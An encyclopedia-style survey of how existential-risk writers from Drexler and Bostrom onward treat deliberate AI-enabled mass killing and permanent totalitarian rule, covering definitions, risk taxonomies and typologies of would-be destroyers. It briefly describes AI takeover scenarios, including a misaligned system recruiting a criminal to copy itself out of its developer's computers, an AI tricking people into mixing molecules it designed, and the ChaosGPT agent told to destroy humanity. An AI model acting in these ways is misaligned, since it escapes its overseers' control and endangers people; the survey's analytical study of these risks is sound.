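# AI-Enabled Mass Violence and Totalitarian Rule in Existential-Risk Thinking

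## When violence or tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently and drastically reduces its potential. Since the 1980s, writers on such events have warned that people could use advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to cause one on purpose. In some of their scenarios, a terrorist group or an army kills so many people that humanity does not survive. In others, a small group seizes a state, or a government gains permanent control of the whole world. These scenarios differ from the better-known fear that AI systems will take control to pursue their own goals, because in them people use AI as a tool.

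No massacre or dictatorship in history meets the definition of an existential catastrophe, however many people it killed. Writers in this field must therefore explain how a future one could, and most of them start from the same paper.

### Bostrom's definition

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

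Bostrom arrived at this by sorting risks along two dimensions. Scope is the size of the group at risk: one person, a country or a people, or all of humankind and its successors. Intensity is how badly each member of the group fares. People can recover from an endurable harm, or at least find ways of coping with it. A terminal harm kills its targets or cripples them irreversibly, so that they lose most of their chance to live the sort of life they aspire to. Death is terminal for a person, and on Bostrom's account so is a lifetime prison sentence. Two levels of intensity and three of scope give six cells, which he filled with examples:

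| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom himself raised the hard case for this grid when he classed "a Nazi-style Reich lasting for a decade" as an endurable global risk, alongside a world war fought with conventional weapons, because humanity could eventually recover from either. He added that "endurable" does not mean acceptable, and that such a Reich could be terminal for many individuals and for the ethnic groups it persecuted.

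A tyranny, however cruel, counts as an existential catastrophe only if it lasts forever, reaches more or less everyone, and destroys most of what humanity could have become. The Third Reich would have qualified if it had covered the whole world and never ended, even with camps and police no crueller than they were. Permanence alone is not enough. A genocide that wipes out a people is permanent, but it counts as a local catastrophe because the rest of humankind goes on.

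In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) later added duration to the grid by extending the scale of scope beyond "global" to "trans-generational" (numerous generations) and "pan-generational" (all or almost all future generations). He called the worst ordinary severity "crushing", meaning death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. Existential risks are those that are at least crushing and pan-generational. A world tyranny that fell after a thousand years and left people able to recover would be far worse than the ten-year Reich, but it would not be existential because its scope would only be trans-generational.

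Nobody can observe that a regime will last forever, so its permanence is hard to establish. Bostrom dealt with this by defining risk relative to what people know at the time. He counted the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk because some of those involved feared that it would ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know that it could not have. By that standard, a regime poses an existential risk if there is some reasonable chance that it is permanent. This is a low standard, and it makes it easy to go from calling a regime terrible to calling it irreversible without arguing for the second claim. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, guard against this by requiring separate evidence that AI could cause a civilisation-scale disaster, that people would fail to stop it, and that the survivors could not rebuild.

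### Extinction, collapse and dystopia

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) divides existential catastrophes into three types by what becomes fixed: extinction, in which no humans remain; unrecoverable collapse, in which humans survive without civilisation; and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form, with little or no value and no way out. Writers in this field call it "lock-in" when values or institutions become so firmly set that they last for a very long time or forever.

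Mass killing mainly threatens extinction and collapse, while tyranny threatens dystopia. AI is relevant to dystopia partly because, as 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out, AI systems, unlike dictators, do not die.

Ord also sorts dystopias by whether none, some or most of their inhabitants want them. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives an example of each on its page about the concept.

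- An enforced dystopia is one that some people want and impose on the others. Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the usual illustration, and North Korea is arguably a stable local instance.
- Nobody wants an undesired dystopia. The writer Scott Alexander imagined a society with two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the arrangement, and it persists because no one can safely be the first to stop.
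- Most people want a desired dystopia, and it is bad anyway. Bostrom's example is a society that hands everything over to digital minds which turn out not to be conscious. It looks as if it is thriving, and there is nobody in it to benefit.

The tyrannies in AI scenarios are mostly enforced dystopias, but the boundary between enforced and desired dystopias is not firm. A regime that could reshape what its subjects believe and want might make them desire the dystopia without improving it, so their contentment would not be enough to determine whether a catastrophe had happened.

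### Misuse, accident, takeover and competition

The outcomes above can have different causes. Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with an AI system that does what they want. In an accident, neither the people nor the system intends harm. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a line because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance, causing an outage. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize power to pursue goals that no human gave them or wants. Competition can also cause damage that nobody intends, as when rival states each deploy unsafe systems because they fear that the others will do so first.

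Most taxonomies have roughly these four parts. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) calls them malicious use, organisational risks, rogue AIs and the AI race. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the Google DeepMind paper that the power-grid example comes from (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), calls them misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In that paper, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means roughly AI that matches highly skilled people across most non-physical tasks.

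The DeepMind definitions of misuse and misalignment leave out a case that matters for the study of tyranny. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user's intentional harm "against the intent of the developer", and misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against that same intent. If the head of an AI company ordered its own system to help him take over a government, and the system obeyed, the case would be neither, because nobody would have gone against the developer's intent. The definition of misuse suits their purpose, since they sort risks by the defences that work against them, and their defences against misuse consist largely of keeping outsiders away from dangerous capabilities. They also warn that their four risk areas overlap and do not cover everything. For a study of tyranny, it is safer to define misuse without mentioning the developer, who may be the person trying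 to seize power.

Some cases combine human misuse with AI takeover. In 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, someone built an autonomous agent named ChaosGPT and instructed it to "destroy humanity". It gathered material on nuclear weapons and posted some tweets, but made no real progress. Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as a warning about people who might deliberately release rogue AIs. If it had succeeded, the result would have looked like an AI takeover, but it would count as misuse because a human supplied the goal. Shah and colleagues imagine the reverse, in which a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of its developer's computers.

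Misuse and takeover are worth distinguishing because a remedy for one may not help with the other. An "aligned" AI system, meaning one that reliably pursues its user's goals, is less likely to seize power for itself but more useful to a user who wants to kill people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think methods without this side effect are possible in principle.

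Hendrycks and colleagues call AI misuse "bottom-up" when it comes from citizens, as when an individual or small group uses AI to cause a disaster. They call it "top-down" when governments or corporations use AI to entrench their own power. They draw this distinction to warn that a government afraid of bottom-up misuse might adopt intense surveillance and restrict AI to a trusted few, which would make top-down misuse easier.

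The distinction between bottom-up and top-down misuse does not correspond exactly to the one between violence and tyranny. States have committed genocides, so mass killing can be top-down. A small group's use of AI to seize a state begins as bottom-up misuse and becomes top-down if the group succeeds.

### Totalitarianism and the singleton

"Totalitarian" has a narrower meaning in political science than in everyday speech. Totalitarian rule tries to control all of social and private life, while authoritarian rule mainly suppresses political rivals and leaves much else alone. Linz and Stepan distinguish the two on four dimensions in *Modern Nondemocratic Regimes*.

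| | Authoritarian | Totalitarian |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralism | Limited in politics, often extensive in the economy and society | Almost none; an official party holds a monopoly of power |
| Ideology | Distinctive attitudes, but no elaborate doctrine | A guiding doctrine that promises a reachable utopia |
| Mobilisation | Little, except at some points in the regime's development | Mass membership of compulsory organisations; hostility to private life |
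| Leadership | Ill-defined limits, but predictable in practice | Undefined limits and great unpredictability, even for insiders |

Linz developed the concept of an authoritarian regime in 1964 from Franco's Spain. Totalitarianism in the full sense is rare. Linz and Stepan found that, of the 125 countries that were not stable democracies between 1978 and 1987, only nine received the worst possible score for political rights and civil liberties in every year. Many Soviet-type regimes had stopped fitting the description after Stalin's death in 1953, so Linz and Stepan put them in a separate category, "post-totalitarian".

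Writers on existential risk use the word "totalitarian" more loosely. The "repressive totalitarian global regime" in Bostrom's 2002 paper is an intolerant and stable world government that realises only a small part of the good that was possible. He does not mention a party or mass mobilisation. This looser usage does little harm if readers distinguish how deeply a regime controls people from how long it lasts. A totalitarian state in one country that collapses after forty years is not an existential catastrophe, but an authoritarian order that covered the world and blocked every alternative forever might well be one, even if it left people's private lives alone.

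In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. An Earth government would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within its reach.

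A singleton need not be a tyranny. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, but so could a democratic world republic whose citizens elect its leaders, or a superintelligent machine that keeps the peace and otherwise stays out of sight. Bostrom says even a universal, self-enforcing moral code could be one. He writes that singletons "could be good, bad, or neutral", and he sees advantages in a good one, which could end arms races that independent states cannot end on their own.

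A bad singleton is dangerous because there are no outside societies to correct it. When a single state goes bad today, rivals may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, foreign technology may reach it, and reformers can point to happier societies abroad.

### A genocide that spares most of humanity

Suppose a state uses AI to find and kill every member of one people, some tens of millions, and the rest of the world survives. On the 2002 grid this is a local terminal catastrophe, not an existential one, and a higher death toll alone would not change that. Bostrom's 2013 paper quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. He believed the difference between 99% and 100% was very much greater, because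 only total extinction removes all future generations.

Bostrom estimates that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, each living about a century, the future holds at least 10<sup>16</sup> human lives. If the survivors rebuilt, a war that killed 99% of the eight billion people now alive would end about 8 × 10<sup>9</sup> lives, less than a millionth of that total.

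That proviso matters because the war would count as an unrecoverable collapse if the survivors never regained civilisation. Bostrom notes, though, that anyone who predicts this needs to explain why recovery would fail. A genocide could also become an existential catastrophe if the regime that carried it out went on to rule the world permanently.

The ranking also depends on an ethical premise, since Bostrom assumes that lives add up in value and that it makes no difference when they occur. Someone who cares mostly about people already alive can accept his classification and still deny that an existential catastrophe is millions of times worse than Parfit's 99% war. The word "existential" describes an event's effect on humanity's future rather than the wrong done to its victims, so the genocide in this example is no less serious a crime because it falls outside the category.

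### A mild world government that nobody can change

Suppose a world government keeps everyone fed, healthy and free to live their private lives as they please, but nobody can ever remove it or change its basic rules. It would be a singleton, but not totalitarian by Linz and Stepan's criteria. Whether it would be an existential catastrophe depends on what it prevents.

If the government in the example halts technological progress for good, Bostrom would class the outcome as "permanent stagnation", which counts as an existential catastrophe however pleasant life is. If it allows progress, the outcome would fall under "flawed realization", in which humanity reaches the highest feasible level of technology in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". The government in the example is irremediable by definition. "Dismally" means that people realise only a small part of the value they could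 otherwise have had, and Bostrom concedes that deciding this takes a value judgement.

Judgements about what counts as a dystopia diverge widely. The EA Forum page observes that, on classical utilitarianism, a world in which everybody permanently lived like the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries might count as one, because a world optimised for happiness would contain much more of it. Few people would call that world "terrible", Ord's word for dystopias. One of Sienicki and Sienicki's existential endpoints, "permanent human disempowerment", does not depend on how good life is. Humanity reaches it by losing all meaningful influence over its long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it, even if it stays prosperous. This definition fits a machine government well but a human one less clearly, since the few people in charge would keep their influence.

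Another reason to fear a mild government is that fixing today's values forever might lock in errors that nobody has noticed yet. This concern does not depend on choosing a moral theory. Bostrom argues that present ideas about what is valuable may be confused, and that humanity should therefore preserve its ability to recognise mistakes and change direction. Hendrycks and colleagues note that if people had trained powerful AI systems on the values of the 1960s, many at the time would have seen nothing wrong with the result. An unchangeable order is therefore risky even when it looks good, though this does not prove that any particular one would be a catastrophe. A democratic world republic whose citizens could rewrite its laws would still be a singleton, but it would escape this objection because its values would stay open to revision.

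## How the first writers described the danger, 1986 to 2008

The fear that governments might use AI to rule or kill without limit is older than Bostrom's definition of existential risk. The engineer K. Eric Drexler (1986) described it in *Engines of Creation*, a popular book about nanotechnology. He meant machines the size of molecules, above all "assemblers", which would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. For the next two decades, most people who wrote about deliberate catastrophe focused more on such machines than on AI. The technology they described now looks dated, but later writers reused much of their reasoning.

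### A state that can do without people

Drexler devoted a chapter to the dangers, two of which need no human malice. Replicating machines might escape and consume the biosphere, an accident nanotechnologists nicknamed "gray goo", and AI systems able to out-think whole societies might gain enough power to displace humanity. He then warned readers not to let the novelty of these threats distract them from an older one, that states could deliberately use both technologies. His section on this, "Engines of Power", also appears in the anniversary edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006).

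He argued that the first state to build a working assembler could create a decisive military force almost overnight. Engineers can design machines that nobody can build yet, because the parts will be atoms, whose behaviour they already know. He called this "design-ahead". The state might therefore have weapon designs ready when it got its first assembler, and because assemblers copy themselves, it could have an abundance of those weapons within days. Automated engineering systems would speed up the development of both the weapon designs and the assembler, and AI systems that could build better AI systems would cause an explosion of capability. Depending on their skills, AI systems might also serve as weapon designers, strategists or fighters.

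Drexler thought nanomachines and AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons because they could do more than destroy. They could also "infiltrate, seize, change, and govern a territory or a world". Police, who have no use for warheads, do have a use for listening devices, and a state with plenty of AI systems that understand speech could listen to everyone "without employing half the population as listeners". He expected medical nanotechnology to repair cells, and pointed out that a government could use similar devices to tranquillise or lobotomise whole populations. He did not see this as a break with the past, since some governments already spied on, tortured and drugged people.

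He went further and asked why states keep people at all. Dogs survived by pleasing people, who bred them at whim, he argued, but states survived largely by using people well as leaders, police and soldiers. Most people in most states are workers, children who will become workers, or adults raising those children. Assemblers would make and move things, and AI could replace engineers, scientists, administrators and even leaders, so a state with such machines could "simply discard people".

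Drexler argued that the outcome depends on whom the state serves. A democracy might welcome no longer needing its citizens as taxpayers or bureaucrats. A state that had evolved to exploit people would no longer have a reason to keep them. Totalitarian governments killed their own citizens by the millions in the twentieth century, even though they still needed labour and genocide was expensive and troublesome to organise. Drexler inferred that they might eliminate people wholesale once technology removed both obstacles. He found "some consolation" in this, because a state able to enslave its subjects biologically would probably just kill them instead.

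Drexler's argument is weakest where it moves from what a state could do to what it would do. The killings he cites happened while the victims' labour was still useful, so they show that economic need did not restrain those governments very well, not that governments kill people for being useless. A state that no longer needs its people has a motive to kill them only if it resents the cost of keeping them, fears that they will revolt, or hates them for some other reason. Such a motive is easy to imagine, but Drexler did not supply one.

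Drexler's argument is also unusual by later standards because the threat is the state itself, not a dictator. He wrote that in totalitarian states neither the rulers nor the ruled are free, and he listed leaders among the people whom AI could replace. He allowed that a state could in principle discard everyone. A state that kept running with no people in it would be hard to distinguish from an AI takeover.

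### A reason to race

Drexler concluded that "we cannot afford to have an oppressive state take the lead". This warning about tyrants is also a reason to hurry. If the first state to make the breakthrough gains decisive force, some of the contenders would use that force to enslave or kill, and the technology will be developed somewhere whatever anyone does, then a decent government should develop it first.

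Any government can use this argument, since few consider themselves oppressive. If two rivals accept it, both will speed up, and each will see the other's haste as confirming the argument.

Hurry also makes accidents more likely. Drexler's answer to accidents was redundancy, which he illustrated with a bridge hung from cables that each break about once a year and take a day to mend. If the bridge needs five cables and has six, it will last about ten years. If it has ten, it will last over ten million years. He thought the same approach could make replicators and AI systems trustworthy, but he conceded that spare parts cost money and that people are seldom willing to pay for the safest possible system. A government that believes it is racing a tyrant will be even less willing to pay for that safety.

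Drexler and his colleagues saw that a race to develop molecular manufacturing was dangerous. The Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter from the 1991 book *Unbounding the Future* by Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, includes a scenario in which Japan leads the field, Europe watches with hostility, and the United States pours resources into catching up. Strategists on all sides play nanotechnology war games in their heads and on their computers, and "come away shaken" by how many winning strategies a technologically superior power would have.

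While Drexler's main question was which state would lead in these technologies, Mark Gubrud doubted that a world of armed rivals could survive them, whoever led. In a paper that the Foresight Institute published online, he considered the military use of assemblers together with what he called "artificial general intelligence", a term that hardly anyone used in the 1990s. He thought that a policy of unilateral "peace through strength" would put the world on course for another world war, and that states would ultimately need a common international security system.

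### Mass destruction by knowledge alone

Bill Joy (2000), chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was more afraid of individuals than of states. His Wired essay, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, concerns genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. The Register (2000) reported at the time that his main worry was self-replication. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities, which only governments could easily obtain. Joy believed that the new technologies would require neither, so anyone with the knowledge could use them, and whatever they released would multiply by itself. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

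Drexler wrote in 1986 that destroying all life with replicators would take a single speck of ordinary elements, whereas bombs need masses of exotic hardware. Joy added that if knowledge is the only barrier, the number of possible culprits grows from a handful of governments to everyone with the right training. But someone who has read how to make a weapon may still lack the equipment or practical skill, and current disputes about AI and biological weapons are largely about how much of the barrier is knowledge.

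AI plays little part in Joy's account of mass murder. He wrote in Wired that he had regarded sentient robots as science fiction until a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil convinced him they were a near-term possibility. He then became alarmed that robots might replicate and replace people, but he did not picture an AI system coaching a terrorist.

Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", wrote the essay's best-known passage about machines and tyranny. Joy took it from Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, where readers learned who wrote it only after turning the page. Kaczynski's bombs killed three people over seventeen years, and Joy told the readers of Wired that he was no apologist for him, but he reproduced the passage because he thought the reasoning deserved an answer.

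Kaczynski considered two possibilities. In one, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until society depends on the machines too heavily to overrule them in practice. Nobody hands over power on purpose, and the machines do not seize it. In the other, people keep control of the machines, but only a tiny elite runs the large systems. Since the elite no longer needs human work, the masses become "a useless burden on the system". A ruthless elite may exterminate them, a humane one may use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until they die out, and a soft-hearted one may look after them like a shepherd.

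Kaczynski's argument is close to Drexler's argument about discarding people, but the actors are human beings who keep control for themselves, and their character decides the outcome. This elite could spare everyone and still have complete power over them.

Joy wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work, rather than have the decent side race ahead. According to Manifest Technology, his model was the Pugwash conferences, where scientists have discussed arms control since 1957, and he complained that they had started "roughly 15 years too late".

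### Bangs, crunches and shrieks

Bostrom's 2002 paper listed lone killers, world governments and runaway machines together as existential risks. He sorted them into four categories, partly by whether humanity ever reaches "posthumanity", his term for a future whose inhabitants have far greater capacities than people have now.

| Label | What happens | An example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate | A terrorist releases destructive nanobots |
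| Crunch | Humans live on but never reach posthumanity | A world government stops technological progress |
| Shriek | Humanity reaches posthumanity in a very narrow form that misses most of what was possible and desirable | A repressive regime rules a posthuman world |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses what people value | Evolution favours beings with no time for anything unproductive |

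Among the bangs, Bostrom ranked eleven entries by how likely he thought they were to cause extinction. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, then nuclear holocaust, then the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and someone shuts it down. Badly programmed superintelligence was fourth, a genetically engineered biological agent fifth and accidental misuse of nanotechnology sixth. Asteroids came second to last. Bostrom meant the order as a basis for discussion rather than a firm claim. He published no probability for any single entry, but he said it would be misguided to put the total chance of existential disaster below 25%.

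His reasons for the top entry combine Drexler's worries with Joy's. Replicators could eat the biosphere, poison it, burn it or block out the sunlight. Designing a destructive replicator seemed much easier than building a worldwide defence against it, so he expected a period of vulnerability before the defence was ready. Governments would struggle to police nanotechnology during that period, because it needs no rare isotopes or large, recognisable factories. Even if a defence arrived in time, two states with nanotechnology might each have strong reasons to build up arms and then to strike first.

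He ranked accidents lower because engineers can prevent them. They can avoid self-replication, or make the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature. These precautions would not stop someone who wants the machines to spread.

In Bostrom's fourth entry, a superintelligence kills people because its makers gave it the wrong goal. His example is a system that turns the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematical problem, killing the person who asked the question. In the fifth, a "tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic" creates a doomsday virus. Bostrom mentions that Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive for mice accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half the vaccinated ones. AI does not help the killer in either the first entry or the fifth.

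Bostrom described tyranny under two different labels. One is the crunch, in which a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement comes to dominate the world, uses advanced surveillance or mind control to protect itself from revolt, and technological progress stops. He cited Huxley's *Brave New World* as a familiar example, and judged crunches much less probable than bangs.

In the shriek, progress continues under bad rulers, who get their power from AI. A small group might control the first superintelligence and choose its goals. If it appeared suddenly and was strong enough to take over the world, the future might reflect only the "idiosyncratic values of the owners or designers". The group would need no army or popular movement. Bostrom thought that shrieks as a class had a substantial probability.

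Another of his shrieks begins when someone copies a human mind into a computer. The copy, called an "upload", makes itself more intelligent, which helps it improve itself further. If this happens fast enough, one upload might become superhuman while everyone else stays roughly as they are. It might then stop anyone else from following, leaving a single former human in control of the world. This scenario doesn't fit neatly under either misuse or AI takeover, because the tyrant and the AI system are the same individual.

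Bostrom's 2002 paper listed AI among the threats, but also among the remedies for misuse. He wanted superintelligence early. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence could advise on policy and speed up the defences against nanotechnology. Getting nanotechnology first, by contrast, would do little to make superintelligence safer.

### A setback, a war and a machine with its own goals

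The astronomer Martin Rees brought fears like Joy's to a wide readership in *Our Final Century* (2003), published in the United States as *Our Final Hour*. He gave our present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century. He discussed superintelligent machines, but he worried more about small groups and individuals misusing biotechnology, and about laboratory mistakes. He bet a thousand dollars that by 2020 an act of bioterror or a "bioerror" would have killed a million people. No known attack killed close to that many. Covid-19 had killed more than a million people by the end of 2020, but scientists have never agreed on whether it began with a laboratory accident.

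Rees's fifty-fifty looks far gloomier than Bostrom's 25%, but it also covers setbacks from which humanity could recover.

Hugo de Garis, a researcher who tried to build artificial brains, expected people to kill each other over AI before anyone had finished building it. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he forecast a war later this century between "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines he called artilects, and "Terrans", who fear that such machines would exterminate humanity. The Terrans strike first because they believe they must act before the machines exist, and the war kills billions with the weapons of the time. Both sides have principled reasons for fighting. The forecast assumes that the public will split into two camps that care enough to fight and that no compromise will hold, and de Garis could offer little evidence for either assumption. Three years earlier, Bostrom had warned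 that people overestimate the likelihood of futures that make good stories.

Eliezer Yudkowsky shifted attention from human intentions to the motives of the machine itself. His chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" appeared in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, in which the economist Bryan Caplan wrote separately about lasting totalitarian rule. Yudkowsky argued that human motives are a tiny fraction of those a mind could have, so a machine will not share ours unless its builders know exactly how to give it them. He also argued that a system that can improve itself may go from harmless to overwhelming too quickly for anyone to correct a mistake. Such a system might kill people without hating them, because it had another use for the atoms they are made of.

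He also named the giant cheesecake fallacy, the mistake of concluding that a superintelligence will do something because it could. A superintelligence could build cheesecakes the size of cities, but that doesn't mean the future will be full of them, because it may have no motive to build them. He was criticizing predictions about machines, but the criticism applies just as well to Drexler's inference that governments able to discard people will do so.

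Yudkowsky left some room for human error about values. He distinguished between failing to build the intended system and building it successfully but finding that the intention itself was wrong. His example of the second was communism, which many of its early supporters embraced out of idealism. If they had been able to program a powerful AI system, they might have told it to bring communism about.

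His argument also creates a difficulty for Bostrom's repressive regime scenario, which requires a small group that can choose a superintelligence's goals. If nobody knows how to do that, a would-be tyrant who switches one on will cause a catastrophe instead of gaining power.

### What nanotechnology did in these arguments

The writers differ in who they thought would act, what AI would contribute and how the story would end.

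| Writer | Who acts | What AI contributes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | States | Weapons, strategy, eavesdropping, replacements for workers and officials | Subjection or death, with death likelier under totalitarian rule |
| Joy | Individuals and small groups | Little help to killers; robots that may replace people | Mostly death |
| Bostrom, repressive regime | The few who control the first superintelligence | The power to take over the world | Subjection to their values |
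| Rees | Small groups, individuals, careless laboratories | Little | Mass death and a setback to civilisation |
| De Garis | Two human factions | The cause of the war | Billions of deaths |
| Yudkowsky | The AI system | Its own goals and the means to reach them | Extinction |

Lone attackers appear only in the scenarios that end in death, which makes sense, because one person with a replicator could destroy the world but could not govern it. Governing takes constant work by many people, and AI matters most to the writers who imagined machines doing that work. None of the six paid much attention to the now standard fear that an AI system might help an ordinary person build a weapon.

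The first writers expected nanotechnology to put mass destruction within an individual's reach. They also thought it would give one state a sudden and decisive lead, and provide the robots, tiny spying devices and drugs with which a government could control or replace its people. Even Yudkowsky relied on nanotechnology, in a scenario where an AI system designs molecules, orders them from commercial laboratories and tricks or pays someone to mix them. Later writers expected AI itself to fill most of these roles. They expect the sudden lead to come from AI systems that speed up AI research, and they fear that a chatbot will give would-be poisoners the knowledge they lack.

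They had good reason to change technologies. In his notebook page *Nanotechnology* (1995, revised July 2026), the statistician Cosma Shalizi recalls being won over by Drexler's book around 1990. He now writes that molecular technology has "very much not developed along Drexlerian lines". The successful work has been wet and chemical, closer to biology than to clockwork, and he does not attribute this to scientists' lack of imagination.

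In the letter that opens the anniversary edition, Drexler drops the tiny self-replicating machines of his original account, calling them needlessly complex and inefficient, and proposes desktop factories instead. This removes the usual route to gray goo but leaves his military argument largely intact. He expected a ten-kilogram factory to make ten kilograms of products within hours. If it could make another factory in ten hours, twenty rounds of copying would produce about a million factories in just over eight days.

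Part of this reasoning applies less easily to AI. Bostrom thought nanotechnology would be hard to police because it needs no large, recognisable plants, whereas developers train the most powerful AI models in enormous data centres, which governments can find. But anyone who obtains a copy of a finished model can duplicate it cheaply and may be able to run it on far less hardware than it took to train.

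## Mass killing by individuals and small groups

In 2000 Bill Joy feared that knowledge alone would soon let anyone kill on a vast scale. In today's version of that fear, an AI system supplies the knowledge, and perhaps some of the planning and skill as well. The argument has four premises:

1. AI spreads the ability to kill at scale to people who lack it now.
2. Some of those people want to use it.
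3. Defences do not keep up.
4. The harm could be large enough to end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

The conclusion needs all four. Someone who accepts everything except the claim about scale should still expect terrible massacres, but not an existential catastrophe.

### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom explored the argument without relying on AI. He began with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

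None of the responses Bostrom considers works. If Szilard asked his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, few would listen, and if he told them, he would spread the secret. A government might close the physics departments, but some of the expelled students would work out the reason, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. After a few cities were destroyed, governments might find the will to confiscate batteries and glass, but people would hide some. In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, what remains of civilisation lives without electricity or glass, under harsh policing. In his pessimistic scenario, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build another bomb.

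In Bostrom's scenario, a few people choose to destroy cities. He calls them the "apocalyptic residual", meaning those who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. He argues that human character varies so much that some small fraction of people will choose any act, however cruel or self-defeating, out of hatred, for revenge or extortion, because of a delusion, or just to see what happens. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a residual that no punishment could deter, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide.

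The more harm a weapon does with each use, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear device in a year, Bostrom thinks most cities might survive. If the same effort could produce a biological agent that kills billions after a single release, he expects that civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one group has to succeed. Biological weapons dominate the debate about AI misuse for much the same reason.

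Bostrom also argues that reducing the number of would-be destroyers helps only a little. Nobody knows whether devastating civilisation with a future weapon would take one attacker or thousands, so he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the number of would-be destroyers prevents disaster only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one, a range that covers about 0.3 of one power of ten. If the possibilities span three powers of ten, halving the number cuts the risk by about 10%, and if they span six, by about 5%.

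Bostrom considers it an open question whether any such technology remains to be discovered, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that none does. The economist Robin Hanson was more sceptical in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He wrote that many people in the technology world claimed small groups could do ever more damage with guns, bombs, poison and germs, but that he had yet to see anyone produce data showing such a trend. This is a fair challenge to anyone who says the trend is already visible. It has less force against Bostrom, because the danger in his scenario comes from a single discovery that no one could have foreseen from earlier data.

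### Who would want to

The philosopher Torres complained that writers on existential risk had studied the weapons closely but lumped their possible users together as "psychopaths" or "terrorists". In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) imagined a world in which every citizen has a "doomsday button" and asked who would push it. Anyone who wanted human extinction would have to accept their own death and want everybody else to die. Few people meet both conditions. Most terrorists and nearly all states want to change the world and then live in it.

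Torres identified five kinds of agent that might cause an existential catastrophe on purpose:

- Idiosyncratic actors have private grievances. Torres thinks the two teenagers who carried out the Columbine school massacre in 1999 would have pushed the button, and expects this type to have the most members.
- Ecoterrorists believe that nature would be better off without people, or at least without industry. Kaczynski wanted to end technological civilisation, not humanity.
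- Religious terrorists include apocalyptic groups which believe that they must destroy the world to save it.
- Rogue states would not seek extinction, but one of them might impose a permanent dictatorship on the world.
- A superintelligent machine is on the list because Torres counts it as an agent in its own right.

In *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Torres added negative utilitarians, who hold that the aim of morality is to minimise suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that this view seems to recommend destroying humanity, since nobody would then be left to suffer. In *Existential Terrorism* (2023), Kallenborn and Ackerman wrote that they knew of no violent group that had adopted the view.

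The typology rests on guesses about how people would use a power they never had, and the cases are hard to classify. In one of the 2016 articles, Torres lists the Islamic State among groups with something like a wish for omnicide, the killing of everyone. In the other, Torres says that weapons of total destruction would interfere with the group's plan to rule the Middle East. Torres also found no notable group that wanted both to kill everyone else and to die. Members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed only themselves, while the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo expected its own followers to survive the world war it hoped to start.

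Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, later sorted agents by goal instead: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting an apocalyptic war, or causing extinction. An agent's goal affects its choice of weapon. Kallenborn and Ackerman give the example of RISE, a radical environmental group that wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small group of people it considered enlightened. It would have had no use for a weapon that left the planet uninhabitable.

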